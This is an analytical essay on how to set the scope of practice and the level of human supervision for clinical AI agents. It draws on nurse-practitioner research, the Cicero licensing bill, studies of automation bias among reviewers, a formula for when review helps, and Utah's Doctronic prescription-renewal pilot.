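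Newer studies are less encouraging about health. *Who Benefits When Nurse Practitioners Gain Independence?* (2026) finds that people with three or more chronic conditions increased their visits to nurse practitioners by 46 percent over four years, while healthier people barely changed whom they saw. Among people with fewer existing conditions, the chance of a new diagnosis of high blood pressure rose by 3.4 percentage points. Yet measured health did not improve, and emergency visits rose slightly among the sicker patients. The benefits of treating high blood pressure can take years to appear, so this is not strong evidence that the extra care was useless. The findings do suggest that a policy meant to relieve physicians of simple cases may mostly bring nurse practitioners complicated ones.

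*Variations in Nurse Practitioner full practice authority in the United States* (Fitzpatrick, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) concludes that independent practice improves access, utilization and outcomes, which is a stronger claim than its data support. Visits to nurse practitioners rose slightly across three states, but the increase was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for differences between counties.

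### Nurse practitioners and physicians in the same emergency rooms

In December 2016, the Veterans Health Administration let its nurse practitioners work without physician supervision, regardless of state law. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) compared these nurse practitioners with physicians, using data from 1.1 million visits to 44 of the agency's emergency departments.

Emergency departments gave nurse practitioners healthier patients, so a simple comparison would have been biased toward the nurse practitioners. In that comparison, their patients went home sooner and were less likely to need a preventable hospital stay within 30 days. To avoid this bias, Chan and Chen used staff schedules, which departments set months in advance. Whether a patient arrives on a day with two nurse practitioners or none is close to random, after accounting for the hospital, the season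 and the day of the week. Similar patients were more likely to see a nurse practitioner when more were on duty, so the researchers could estimate the effect of seeing one by comparing outcomes between those days.

Seeing a nurse practitioner lengthened the visit by 11 percent and raised its cost by 7 percent. It also raised preventable hospitalizations by 20 percent, roughly two extra per 1,000 visits, but did not significantly affect deaths. Nurse practitioners earn about half as much as physicians, but Chan and Chen estimate that assigning them a quarter of all patients still costs the agency a net $129 million a year. If nurse practitioners treated only the least complex quarter, the extra cost would be about a fifth as large.

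The gap in time and cost between nurse practitioners and physicians grew with the difficulty of the case. For the roughly 5 percent of visits with the deadliest diagnoses, nurse practitioners spent 25 percent more and were 26 percentage points more likely to admit the patient. Their patients had more preventable hospitalizations than physicians' patients among simpler cases but fewer among the most severe, possibly because nurse practitioners had already provided so much extra care in those cases. A scope limited to simple cases would save money, but it would not necessarily remove the difference in preventable hospitalizations.

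Productivity also varied more among individual practitioners than between the two professions. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner would be more productive than a randomly chosen physician 38 percent of the time. Chan called professional title "a coarse signal of productivity" in an interview with Smith for *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED*, published by the American Medical Association. The association opposes wider scope for nurse practitioners, and its article puts more weight on the average gap than Chan does. The variation among individuals is a reason to grant a scope to a particular tested version of an AI agent, since "AI" as a category would be an even coarser signal than a professional title.

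These results are compatible with the gains in mental health because the studies covered different groups of people. Alexander and Schnell measured the health of whole populations, including people who would otherwise have gone untreated. Chan and Chen's patients had already reached an emergency room and would have seen a physician if no nurse practitioner had been on duty. A state with too few psychiatrists can therefore benefit from a wider scope even if a psychiatrist would have treated each patient somewhat better.

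Emergency care is also unusually difficult. Chan and Chen cite a study by Currie and Zhang (2025) in which nurse practitioners and physician assistants may have done no worse than physicians in the same agency's primary care clinics, but most of that study covers years when supervision was still mandatory.

Someone has to sort cases before the simple ones can go to one practitioner and the difficult ones to another. In the emergency departments, nurse practitioners treated 11 percent of the most severe cases, compared with 24 percent of the rest. Chan and Chen suggest that severe cases went to nurse practitioners when triage staff misjudged how ill a patient was or when no physician was free.

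### Can a scope depend on the patient's condition?

The Cicero bill sorts cases by the patient's condition and by how independently the AI acts. Its L1, L2 and L3 licenses allow increasing autonomy.

| Patient's condition | AI provides information | AI gives advice | AI acts under supervision | AI acts unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | No license | No license | No license, or L2 if it orders tests, drugs or devices | L3 |
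| Chronic or non-critical | No license | No license | L2 | L3 |
| Critical or time-sensitive | No license | L1 | L2 | L3 |

The table forbids no combination, so a company could apply for a license to treat heart attacks without supervision. However, the state could restrict a provisional license to certain conditions, and the bill bars AI from prescribing controlled substances. The unsupervised column sets the same requirement for giving vaccine advice as for treating a stroke, so the table does little to separate safe unsupervised work from dangerous work.

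Under a more detailed test elsewhere in the bill, an act is within scope if the license allows it, it meets the standard of care expected of a prudent human practitioner, and it fits the model's validated specifications, training data and intended use, as the company described them in its filing. This resembles the training-based scopes in Idaho and Oregon, except that the license holder writes the description. Unless the state demands evidence for each use a company names, a broad description would produce a broad scope. Later restrictions would be difficult, because a rule that materially narrows the scope needs the approval of two-thirds of an advisory board and substantial evidence of a safety risk.

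A woman might tell an agent that she has a headache. Her condition is non-critical if the cause is muscle tension, but critical if blood is leaking around her brain. Nobody can tell which category applies without at least a provisional diagnosis, and the agent makes that diagnosis.

The bill classifies the case by the patient's symptoms and the information "reasonably available" at the time. A company that reasonably relied on that information does not break the law if the condition turns out to be worse. This is fair in principle, since no physician can be right every time. But the agent's questions determine much of that information. If it never asks whether the pain began suddenly, the record will describe an ordinary headache. A regulator could argue that the answer was reasonably available because one more question would have obtained it. The bill does not resolve this question, though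 it requires the company to report serious harm from a failure to pass on an urgent case.

For an agent that only advises, the law could require a license for some diagnoses but not others. Advice about a brain hemorrhage may need an L1 license, while advice about a tension headache needs none. At the start of a conversation with a general symptom checker, there is no way to tell which kind of advice it will give.

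A better scope would use facts available before the diagnosis. It might cover adults under 50 whose physician has already diagnosed migraine, whose current headache resembles earlier ones, and who answer no to a fixed set of questions about warning signs. The agent would refer everyone else to a human. Patients may still give wrong answers, but an inspector can check whether the agent asked the questions and followed the rule. Prescription renewals suit this approach because the diagnosis already exists, and Utah's pilot narrows the scope further with a list of permitted drugs.

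### Limits that software can enforce in advance

A nurse practitioner can write a prescription outside their legal scope of practice. A pharmacist or insurer may stop it, but otherwise the licensing board will probably hear about it only if someone complains, perhaps after the patient has taken the drug.

A clinic can build some of an agent's limits into the software around it. The prescribing tool might accept only 40 named drugs, reject any increase in dose, and block an order unless the record contains a kidney test from the past year. The clinic can also deny the agent access to records it doesn't need. These checks can run as ordinary code outside the language model, so nothing a patient types will change them.

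Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, gives a reason to base limits on actions. A developer can define an agent's possible actions in advance and record each one, whereas important facts about the world may be impossible to observe. In the headache example, the order for painkillers can be recorded even though the bleeding is hidden. Osogami is mainly concerned with much larger catastrophes, and argues that individually harmless actions can become dangerous in a long sequence. This can happen with prescriptions too. If a rule allows a 10 percent increase at each renewal, an agent could more than double the dose in eight renewals, so the limit should also apply to the total change.

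Code cannot enforce everything in a scope of practice. It can block a dose above 20 milligrams, but a rule against doses that are "unsuitable for this patient" depends on judgment. An agent can also tell someone to stop taking a heart drug without using a prescribing tool. The clinic has to rely on testing and reading transcripts to address harm that comes through conversation.

The right scope therefore depends on where the agent works as well as on the model. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as defense, banking and aviation about AI in software engineering for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026). They propose that an agent's authority should match the technical limits, testing and human oversight around it, because too much authority creates risk and too little creates needless work. They have not yet tested this hypothesis, but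 it would explain why the same agent could safely renew 40 drugs in one clinic and only ten in another without access to laboratory results.

### Which tasks are suitable for unsupervised work?

An agent's scope should depend most on how bad a plausible mistake could be. Most patients will be fine if an agent renews their blood-pressure tablets a day late, but a patient could die if it changes a weekly dose of methotrexate, an arthritis drug, to a daily one. Both tasks are renewals, so a scope that permits all renewals is too broad.

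A clinic can easily undo a mistaken order by canceling it before the patient collects it, and can make more mistakes reversible by holding each order for a few hours. But this helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. A task needs automatic checks or regular audits if its errors are likely to go unnoticed, as with a skipped kidney test, because complaints will not reveal them.

The agent must also recognize cases outside its scope. Suppose 10,000 people consult an agent about headaches, and ten have a brain hemorrhage. An agent that refers 90 percent of the hemorrhages and 5 percent of the other cases to a human makes about 500 referrals and misses one hemorrhage. A more cautious version might refer 99 percent of the hemorrhages but also 30 percent of the other cases. It would miss one hemorrhage in every 100,000 patients, but it would refer about 3,000 of every 10,000. In a town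 with few clinicians, those patients might wait so long that the extra caution did them little good.

A board should also use these criteria to decide how much evidence to demand. If errors are minor, visible and easy to correct, a few hundred error-free cases and good monitoring may be enough. If an error could kill someone before anybody noticed, the board should require prior review until a trial has shown that such errors are extremely rare, which could take tens of thousands of cases.

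### An illustration from tax

The same criteria can divide a job outside medicine, such as that of a hypothetical agent that does taxes for a self-employed designer in the United States.

The agent could gather bank statements, invoices and income forms unsupervised if it has read-only access to the accounts. If it misses a $6,000 payment that a client reported to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the IRS may notice the mismatch and send a letter. But nobody is likely to point out $3,000 of missed deductible expenses, which would make the designer overpay by $660 at a 22 percent tax rate. The agent should therefore show the designer what it found and how that differs from last year.

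The agent could also calculate the tax on its own. A draft return has no effect until someone files it, and a separate program can repeat the arithmetic to check it. The scope is fairly easy to write, because tax law already sorts most matters by form. The agent might handle business income and a home office, but hand over the case if a document mentions a foreign company. As with the headache, some cases will look simpler than they are. If a foreign bank account appears in none of the documents, the agent will miss it unless it asks about foreign accounts.

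Filing is harder to undo. Taxpayers can correct many mistakes with an amended return, but a married couple that files jointly normally cannot switch to separate returns after the deadline. The designer also has to sign the return under penalty of perjury. The agent should stop before filing and wait for approval, with the unusual items at the top of the page so that the designer sees them before signing.

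If the IRS audits the return, the agent could find the receipts and draft a reply. It should not send the reply by itself, because a careless answer can lead the examiner to look at other years, and the agent cannot take it back. Generally, only attorneys, certified public accountants and other authorized people may represent a taxpayer before the IRS, so one of them should decide what to say.

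## Does human supervision make an AI agent's work safer?

Even when a case falls within an AI agent's scope of practice, the law may require a human to check the agent's decision. Checking makes the agent's work safer if the agent makes many mistakes and the reviewer can recognize them. As the agent improves, the reviewer has fewer mistakes to catch and more correct decisions to wrongly overrule, so requiring human review of every case can eventually do more harm than good. Experiments suggest that reviewers miss many AI errors, but researchers have rarely tested this with agents that treat real patients.

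### How do people supervise each other?

Medical residents gain independence in stages. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education, which accredits American residency programs, defines three levels of supervision. Under direct supervision, the supervising physician is normally in the room. Under indirect supervision, the supervisor is elsewhere but available to help. Under oversight, the supervisor reviews the care afterward and gives feedback. The level depends on both the task and the resident, who may treat pneumonia alone long before doing a spinal tap without someone watching.

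A nurse practitioner's collaborative agreement with a physician is usually looser. It may require only that the physician review some charts each month and be reachable by phone, so the two can work in different towns.

Some rules cap how many people one supervisor may oversee. Texas generally lets a physician delegate prescribing to at most the equivalent of seven full-time nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Medicare, the federal health program for older Americans, pays anesthesiologists for directing anesthesia in up to four operations at once, with a nurse anesthetist or another qualified person beside each patient. The anesthesiologist must take part in the most demanding moments, such as putting the patient to sleep, and stay close enough to handle an emergency.

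Each of these arrangements has a rough equivalent for AI agents.

| Among people | For an AI agent | What the human can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor in the room | A clinician approves every order before it takes effect | Any error the clinician recognizes |
| Supervisor available | The agent acts while a clinician monitors it and can take over | Errors that set off an alarm or that the agent refers |
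| Review afterward | A clinician reads a sample of finished cases | Further errors of the same kind |

Human monitoring of an AI agent is often weaker than it sounds. In the STAT opinion article *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) compare the monitoring clinician to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student turns up at the office. This kind of monitoring relies on the agent to recognize when a case is too hard for it. A resident on a night shift must also recognize this, but the supervisor has worked with that resident and knows roughly when they call for help.

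A cap on the number of agents per supervisor would achieve little, because one agent can do the work of thousands of people. The cap should be on cases per reviewer instead. If an agent handles 1,000 renewals a day and a careful check takes two minutes, checking them all takes 33 hours. One clinician working an eight-hour day would have 29 seconds for each.

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, adapt graded independence to software with a five-level scale. At the lowest two levels, the AI only informs or advises. At the third, it prepares an order that a human must approve, and at the fourth, it carries out certain actions without case-by-case approval. At the fifth, it manages care over time and adapts as it goes. They assign a level to each action in a particular workflow, so the same agent could renew a blood-pressure drug at the fourth level and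 propose a new drug at the third. The scheme doesn't require clinics to move up the scale. Liu and Liu have not yet tested whether different people would classify the same system the same way.

### When does a second look help?

Suppose an agent makes the wrong decision in a share e of its cases. A reviewer checks every decision, corrects a share c of the wrong ones, and mistakenly overturns a share f of the right ones. The error rate after review is

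e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

The first part is the errors the reviewer missed, and the second is the errors the reviewer added. Review therefore lowers the error rate only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of an agent's errors and wrongly overturns 3 percent of its correct decisions. An agent that errs in 10 percent of cases makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. The reviewer corrects 50 of them but overturns 27 of the 900 correct decisions, which leaves 77 errors, or 7.7 percent. If a better agent errs in only 2 percent of cases, the same reviewer corrects 10 of its 20 errors but overturns about 29 correct decisions. That leaves 39 errors, or 3.9 percent, almost twice as many as the agent made alone. This reviewer reduces total errors only when the agent errs in more than about 5.7 percent of cases.

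The calculation assumes that each case has one right decision and that the reviewer performs equally well with every agent. In practice, c may fall as agents improve, because the remaining errors are harder to spot. But f may also fall if reviewers learn to interfere less.

It also assumes that every error does equal harm, which is often wrong. A reviewer who mistakenly blocks a renewal may delay it by only a day, whereas an agent that overlooks failing kidneys may put the patient in the hospital. With the better agent, review would still reduce total harm if the errors it corrected were, on average, more than about three times as harmful as the errors it added. A regulator therefore needs to know what kinds of mistakes reviewers make as well as how many.

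A clinic can also require a second clinician to agree before anyone changes the agent's decision. If the two clinicians judged independently, they would correct only 25 percent of the agent's errors, but they would wrongly overturn just 0.09 percent of its correct decisions. The better agent's error rate would be about 1.6 percent, lower than without review. The second clinician would see only the 4 percent of cases that the first wanted to change. Real colleagues influence each other, so the actual error rate would probably be between 1.6 and 3.9 percent.

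### How well do people and AI work together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them improved performance when the people were better than the AI and reduced it when the AI was better, much as the formula predicts.

The same researchers have since built a system of AI agents that finds and analyzes new studies of generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the system's October 2026 results, drawn from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people without it by about half a standard deviation. But in the much smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by about a third of a standard deviation.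 Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the job. That is only a correlation, but it is a reason to give a clinician the parts of a case that the agent handles badly instead of asking the clinician to review everything.

The medical evidence is similar. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies concluded that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone or the stronger of the two, though AI generally helped the clinicians, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, which also summarizes the review, adds that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other.

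*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had access missed most of the benefit it could have provided.

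Other studies are more favorable to teams. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most reported benefits, usually in short-term task performance and seldom in patients' health. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* describes a 2025 study by Zöller and colleagues in which combined diagnoses from clinicians and language models were more accurate than those of either group alone. A statistical method merged the separate answers without a clinician deciding whether to accept the models' answers, so the different strengths of both groups contributed to the result.

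Most of these experiments tested people who received advice from an AI and then made the decision themselves. In contrast, when a clinician reviews an agent's orders, each order goes through unless the clinician objects. This probably makes reviewers less likely to spoil a correct decision, but also less likely to stop a wrong one. The experiments are therefore a better guide to the general problem than to the values of c and f in a particular clinic.

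### Why do reviewers miss errors?

People tend to accept a computer's recommendation even when other information contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

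When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20 percent correctly and the most experienced 46 percent, and these two figures correspond to c in the formula. Even the most experienced missed more than half of the errors, and reviewers might be less alert with a real system that was wrong less often.

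Training does not seem to solve the problem of automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a randomized trial by Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an AI's answers, according to Bihorac (2026) in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*. Physicians who could consult accurate AI advice on six cases scored 84.9 percent, but the score was 73.3 percent when three of the six suggestions contained planted errors. One false suggestion cited a nerve and muscle test that was not in the case file.

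Bihorac also describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which the accuracy of 457 American clinicians fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on helped very little, so people will not necessarily review an agent's work better when it explains its decisions.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that reviewers also defer more when an answer is harder to check. This is a problem for prior review, because difficult cases are the main reason to have a reviewer. A clinician can check a dose against a table in seconds, but checking whether the agent asked the right questions could mean interviewing the patient again.

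Automation bias may be weaker in ordinary practice. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with the notes of those who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, so there was no sign that physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments. They may have reasoned for themselves or paid the chatbot little attention.

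### Would AI do better without physicians?

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026), Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that AI already matches or outperforms physicians at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They expect that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, physicians who try to correct it will make care worse. They think such systems could be ready for some tasks by 2030.

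Two of the four have a lot to gain from this. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, an online clinic that Neal Khosla runs. That is a reason to look closely at which studies support the argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

In an interview for Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel illustrated the argument with an AI that is right 99.9 percent of the time. The formula supports his point. A reviewer who corrects half of such an agent's errors would have to overturn fewer than about 1 in 2,000 of its correct decisions to do more good than harm, unless the corrected errors were much more serious than the new ones. But the 99.9 percent figure is hypothetical, and most of the article's evidence comes from simulated cases. Southwick reports that the cardiologist Eric Topol objected for this reason, saying that AI's superiority "remains unproven."

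The article does have some evidence from real patients, drawn from 461 visits at Cedars-Sinai. An AI system's treatment recommendations were optimal 77.1 percent of the time and the physicians' 67.1 percent, according to Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026). Emanuel and Baker-Butler stress that the physicians had access to the AI's recommendations. The physicians may not have read them, however, so this is better evidence about the AI than about the effect of a required review.

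Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, questions what such studies measure. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, he points out that better performance on one step in care often fails to improve patients' health. In a randomized trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, an AI assistant improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. This is a strong objection to removing physicians on the basis of diagnostic scores, but it applies equally to keeping them, since hardly anyone has shown that a physician's approval of an AI's decisions improves patients' health.

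The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies in 2026 under which AI should assist physicians and not make decisions autonomously. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, asks whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. Many people would not, but their reluctance is not evidence about whether AI can safely renew prescriptions. The AMA also represents physicians, whose work is at stake.

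Robert Wachter co-wrote the proposal for licensing clinical AI with Bergman and Emanuel, but he disagrees with Emanuel on this question. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026) accepts that AI will often outperform physicians once someone has assembled the facts, and that physicians may sometimes get in the way. But he thinks the article neglects what else physicians bring to a visit, and he cites the experiment by Bean and colleagues, in which people using chatbots did far worse than the chatbots alone.

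Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that Bean's participants were describing somebody else's symptoms, and might type "bad headache" where a person who really had the worst headache of their life would say so. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to one of their two counterexamples, a study in which a Google system collected patients' complaints better than physicians did. The patients in that study were actors describing symptoms they did not have. Their other counterexample, the 461 visits at Cedars-Sinai, is stronger because the AI gathered information from real patients in an online chat.

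### What do clinicians think about signing off?

*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 American clinicians who can prescribe. Few would let AI prescribe without a clinician's approval. Support was 5 percent or less for new prescriptions and for refills of high-risk drugs. For refills of low-risk drugs, it was 23.5 percent when the patient had no complex conditions and 14 percent when the patient did. Most respondents came from one university-associated hospital system, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer.

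About two-thirds would permit AI prescribing only if the agent stopped and called a clinician whenever its confidence fell below a set level. This works only if the agent's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it is right about 95 percent of the time when it reports 95 percent confidence. LaRocco and colleagues note that language models tend to be overconfident.

Good calibration could make review much more useful. Suppose the agent that errs in 2 percent of cases refers the 100 cases in every 1,000 that it is least sure about, and these contain 16 of its 20 errors. The reviewer described earlier would correct eight of them and spoil two or three correct decisions. About 15 errors would remain, compared with 20 without review and 39 if the same person reviewed everything. The reviewer would also have a tenth of the work. But the four errors that the agent was confident about would reach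 patients without review.

Clinicians also want different information depending on why the agent is unsure. When several treatments were reasonable, 71 percent wanted to see the options side by side. When the agent had seen too few similar patients, 47 percent wanted it to show the clinical data without a recommendation, and 37 percent still wanted the options. Withholding the recommendation should reduce automation bias because clinicians would have no recommendation to defer to.

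Liability was the respondents' biggest worry. One wrote that if clinicians bore any responsibility for the AI's mistakes, "then I would never want to use AI." Another thought clinicians who took on the liability should be paid for it. In four hypothetical cases of a serious drug reaction, respondents held the developer, the regulator and the health system more responsible, on average, than the clinician and the patient. They held the clinician slightly more responsible for approving an uncertain recommendation than for approving a confident one, a difference of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 5.

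LaRocco and colleagues conclude that clinicians accept liability only when they can see the agent's confidence level and make a real decision. They did not test this directly in their survey or ask what happens when a clinician has very little time. A clinician with 29 seconds per renewal could be blamed for decisions that nobody could have checked properly in that time.

### What else does supervision provide?

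Supervision gives patients someone to hold accountable. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarizes an article by two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, who argue that clinicians must remain accountable for treatment decisions no matter how accurate AI becomes. In their view, an AI cannot accept a risk on a patient's behalf or take responsibility for the result. But a clinic can name a responsible physician without requiring that physician to approve every order. Hospital laboratory directors already answer for thousands of automated blood tests they never see.

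Reviewers' corrections also show where the agent fails, and clinicians can learn about their patients from routine approvals. One clinician in the survey uses refill requests to notice which patients are overdue for a visit. If an agent took over the refills, the clinic would need another way to find those patients.

A third benefit is that a person can take over when the agent fails. Emanuel told Southwick that hospitals will still need physicians who can work without AI during power outages and cyberattacks. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) likewise calls for preserving the independent expertise that oversight requires. Clinicians may lose that expertise if they stop using it, a problem known as deskilling.

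The evidence on deskilling comes mostly from colonoscopy, where AI points out possible polyps on the screen. One study reported that endoscopists became worse at finding growths on their own after a period of using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, did not find this decline in Norway. They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after AI use. The less experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 31.9 percent of procedures before using AI, 39.5 percent while using it, and 36.3 percent afterward. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the first and last periods. The experienced group stayed at 27 to 28 percent throughout.

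The study included so few endoscopists that it could have missed a modest loss of skill. It also provides little evidence about clinicians who only approve an agent's decisions, because the Norwegian endoscopists carried out every procedure themselves. A clinic that wants its reviewers to be able to take over should have them treat some patients from start to finish.

Despite these benefits, supervision can make services more expensive and harder to get. If a physician's time costs $150 an hour, a two-minute check adds $5 to each prescription renewal. The bigger problem is often delay, or having no service at all where nobody is available to check. When states stopped requiring physicians to oversee nurse practitioners' prescribing, mental health improved most where psychiatrists were scarce.

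The delay caused by human review can cancel out its safety benefit. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in one of every 1,000 renewals, and a reviewer catches half of them. Review then prevents five serious errors in 10,000 renewals. If waiting for approval causes a tenth of patients to run out of tablets, and running out seriously harms one in 200 of them, the delay seriously harms five patients in 10,000. The clinic could avoid most of this harm by letting the agent issue a few days' supply while the patient waits, if the drug is safe to continue for that long.

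### When could sampling replace approval?

A clinic that reviews every case collects much of the evidence it needs to decide whether to keep doing so. But a low rate of corrections could mean that the agent is good or that the reviewers have stopped paying attention. To tell the difference, the clinic could have clinicians decide a random set of cases without seeing the agent's answers, then ask a panel to settle the disagreements. This would give an estimate of e.

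The clinic could estimate c, the share of wrong decisions that reviewers catch, by planting wrong decisions among the real ones, much as airport software adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. About 100 planted errors would give an estimate to within 10 percentage points. The share of correct decisions that reviewers overturn is smaller, so measuring it takes more cases. With 1,000 correct decisions, the clinic could estimate a rate of 3 percent to within about one percentage point. The software would have to keep planted orders from reaching a pharmacy.

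If these figures show that reviewers cause about as much harm as they prevent, the clinic has good reason to stop requiring a reviewer to approve every case. It should first try to improve the review, for example by requiring a second opinion before a reviewer overturns the agent's decision. A low overall error rate does not justify the change if a few of the remaining errors could be fatal and reviewers are good at catching those.

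Sampling also works only when the clinic can quickly correct or stop the agent, and it suits tasks in which single errors do limited harm. A reviewer who reads a chart on Friday can prevent the agent from repeating a dosing error made on Tuesday, but cannot protect the patient who already took the wrong dose. Even for these tasks, the clinic should keep prior review for cases the agent refers and for groups of patients with which the agent has little experience.

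The change should apply to one task at a time, and the clinic should be able to reverse it. Liu and Liu propose downgrading or suspending an agent's authority when the conditions that justified it no longer hold. A new base model or a sudden rise in errors among the sampled cases would be a reason to do so. Utah's prescription pilot also sets the amount of review by stage.

Somebody other than the developer should approve the change, because the developer or its customers save money on every review they drop. Only 5 percent of the clinicians in LaRocco's survey would let AI companies set the confidence level at which an agent must call for help. About 60 percent preferred a regulator, an independent clinical board or a body with several kinds of members.

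## What happened when Utah let AI systems handle prescriptions?

Since January 2026, an AI system made by the telehealth company Doctronic has interviewed patients in Utah who need a prescription renewed and recommended whether to renew it. The state planned to reduce physicians' role over three phases. About seven months after the launch, physicians were still approving every renewal, so the pilot had produced figures on how often they agreed with the AI but no evidence about how it performs unsupervised.

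### A promise not to enforce the law

The Utah legislature created the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office runs a regulatory sandbox, which waives specific rules for a company for a limited time under agreed conditions. The office can waive a rule only if the agency that enforces it also signs. For medicine, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* contains the pilot's terms. Both agencies and the company signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot on January 6, 2026, in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*.

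Under the agreement, the division promises to take no action for unlicensed practice when Doctronic's AI authorizes a renewal, as long as the company keeps to the terms. The agreement is not legally a license, but in practice it is close to a narrow one, since it lets the AI do work that would otherwise be illegal. Bressman, who co-wrote the proposal modeled on nurse practitioners, described the approval as "giving something that is not human a medical license," according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*.

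The state can withdraw this promise much more easily than it can revoke a physician's license. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy may end the agreement at any time for any reason, and a company has no property right in taking part, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (FAQ). This arrangement suits an experiment because the state can stop a dangerous system without first proving a case against it. It would work less well for a permanent service, since patients could lose access overnight.

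The promise also protects physicians. Under the October 2025 terms, every renewal names a physician, but the division agreed not to discipline that physician for unprofessional conduct if they merely served as the named prescriber, relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient. The state has therefore given up much of its power to discipline these physicians, though patients can still sue them. Yet the FAQ describes the licensing standards for responsible professionals as "untouched".

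Utah could not waive federal law. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene. The pilot therefore also depends on the FDA staying out, though the agency made no commitment to Utah in the agreement.

Both academic licensing proposals would require an AI to pass an exam first, but Doctronic did not have to. Its application cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits, which two of the company's founders had co-written. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of cases, and its treatment plan was consistent with the clinician's in 99.2 percent. The study was weak evidence about renewals, because treating a new complaint is a different task from noticing that an old prescription has become unsafe.

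### How does a patient get a renewal?

The patient opens a free account, proves their identity through an outside service, and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name and reads the drug and dose. It then searches Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.

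Next, the AI asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether the patient has noticed side effects. It also asks about other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If its guidelines support a renewal, it can authorize a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug or change a dose. The charge is $4, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore.

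The AI must refer a case to a physician if the case is too complex, if the information conflicts, or if the patient may have a complication from the drug. The agreement does not define "too complex." Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it to a Doctronic physician.

The original drug list has 192 entries, ranging from vitamins and laxatives to antidepressants, contraceptives, diabetes drugs and blood thinners. It contains no controlled substances, and the company also left out injectable drugs. As a scope of practice, the list is clear and easy for software to enforce.

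The AI's limited information about patients is a weaker point. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office acknowledges that Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected but lacks much of a full health record, such as kidney tests, blood-pressure readings and new diagnoses. A patient whose kidneys have deteriorated may need to stop taking metformin, a diabetes drug. Surescripts would show only that the patient keeps collecting it, and the patient may not know the test result.

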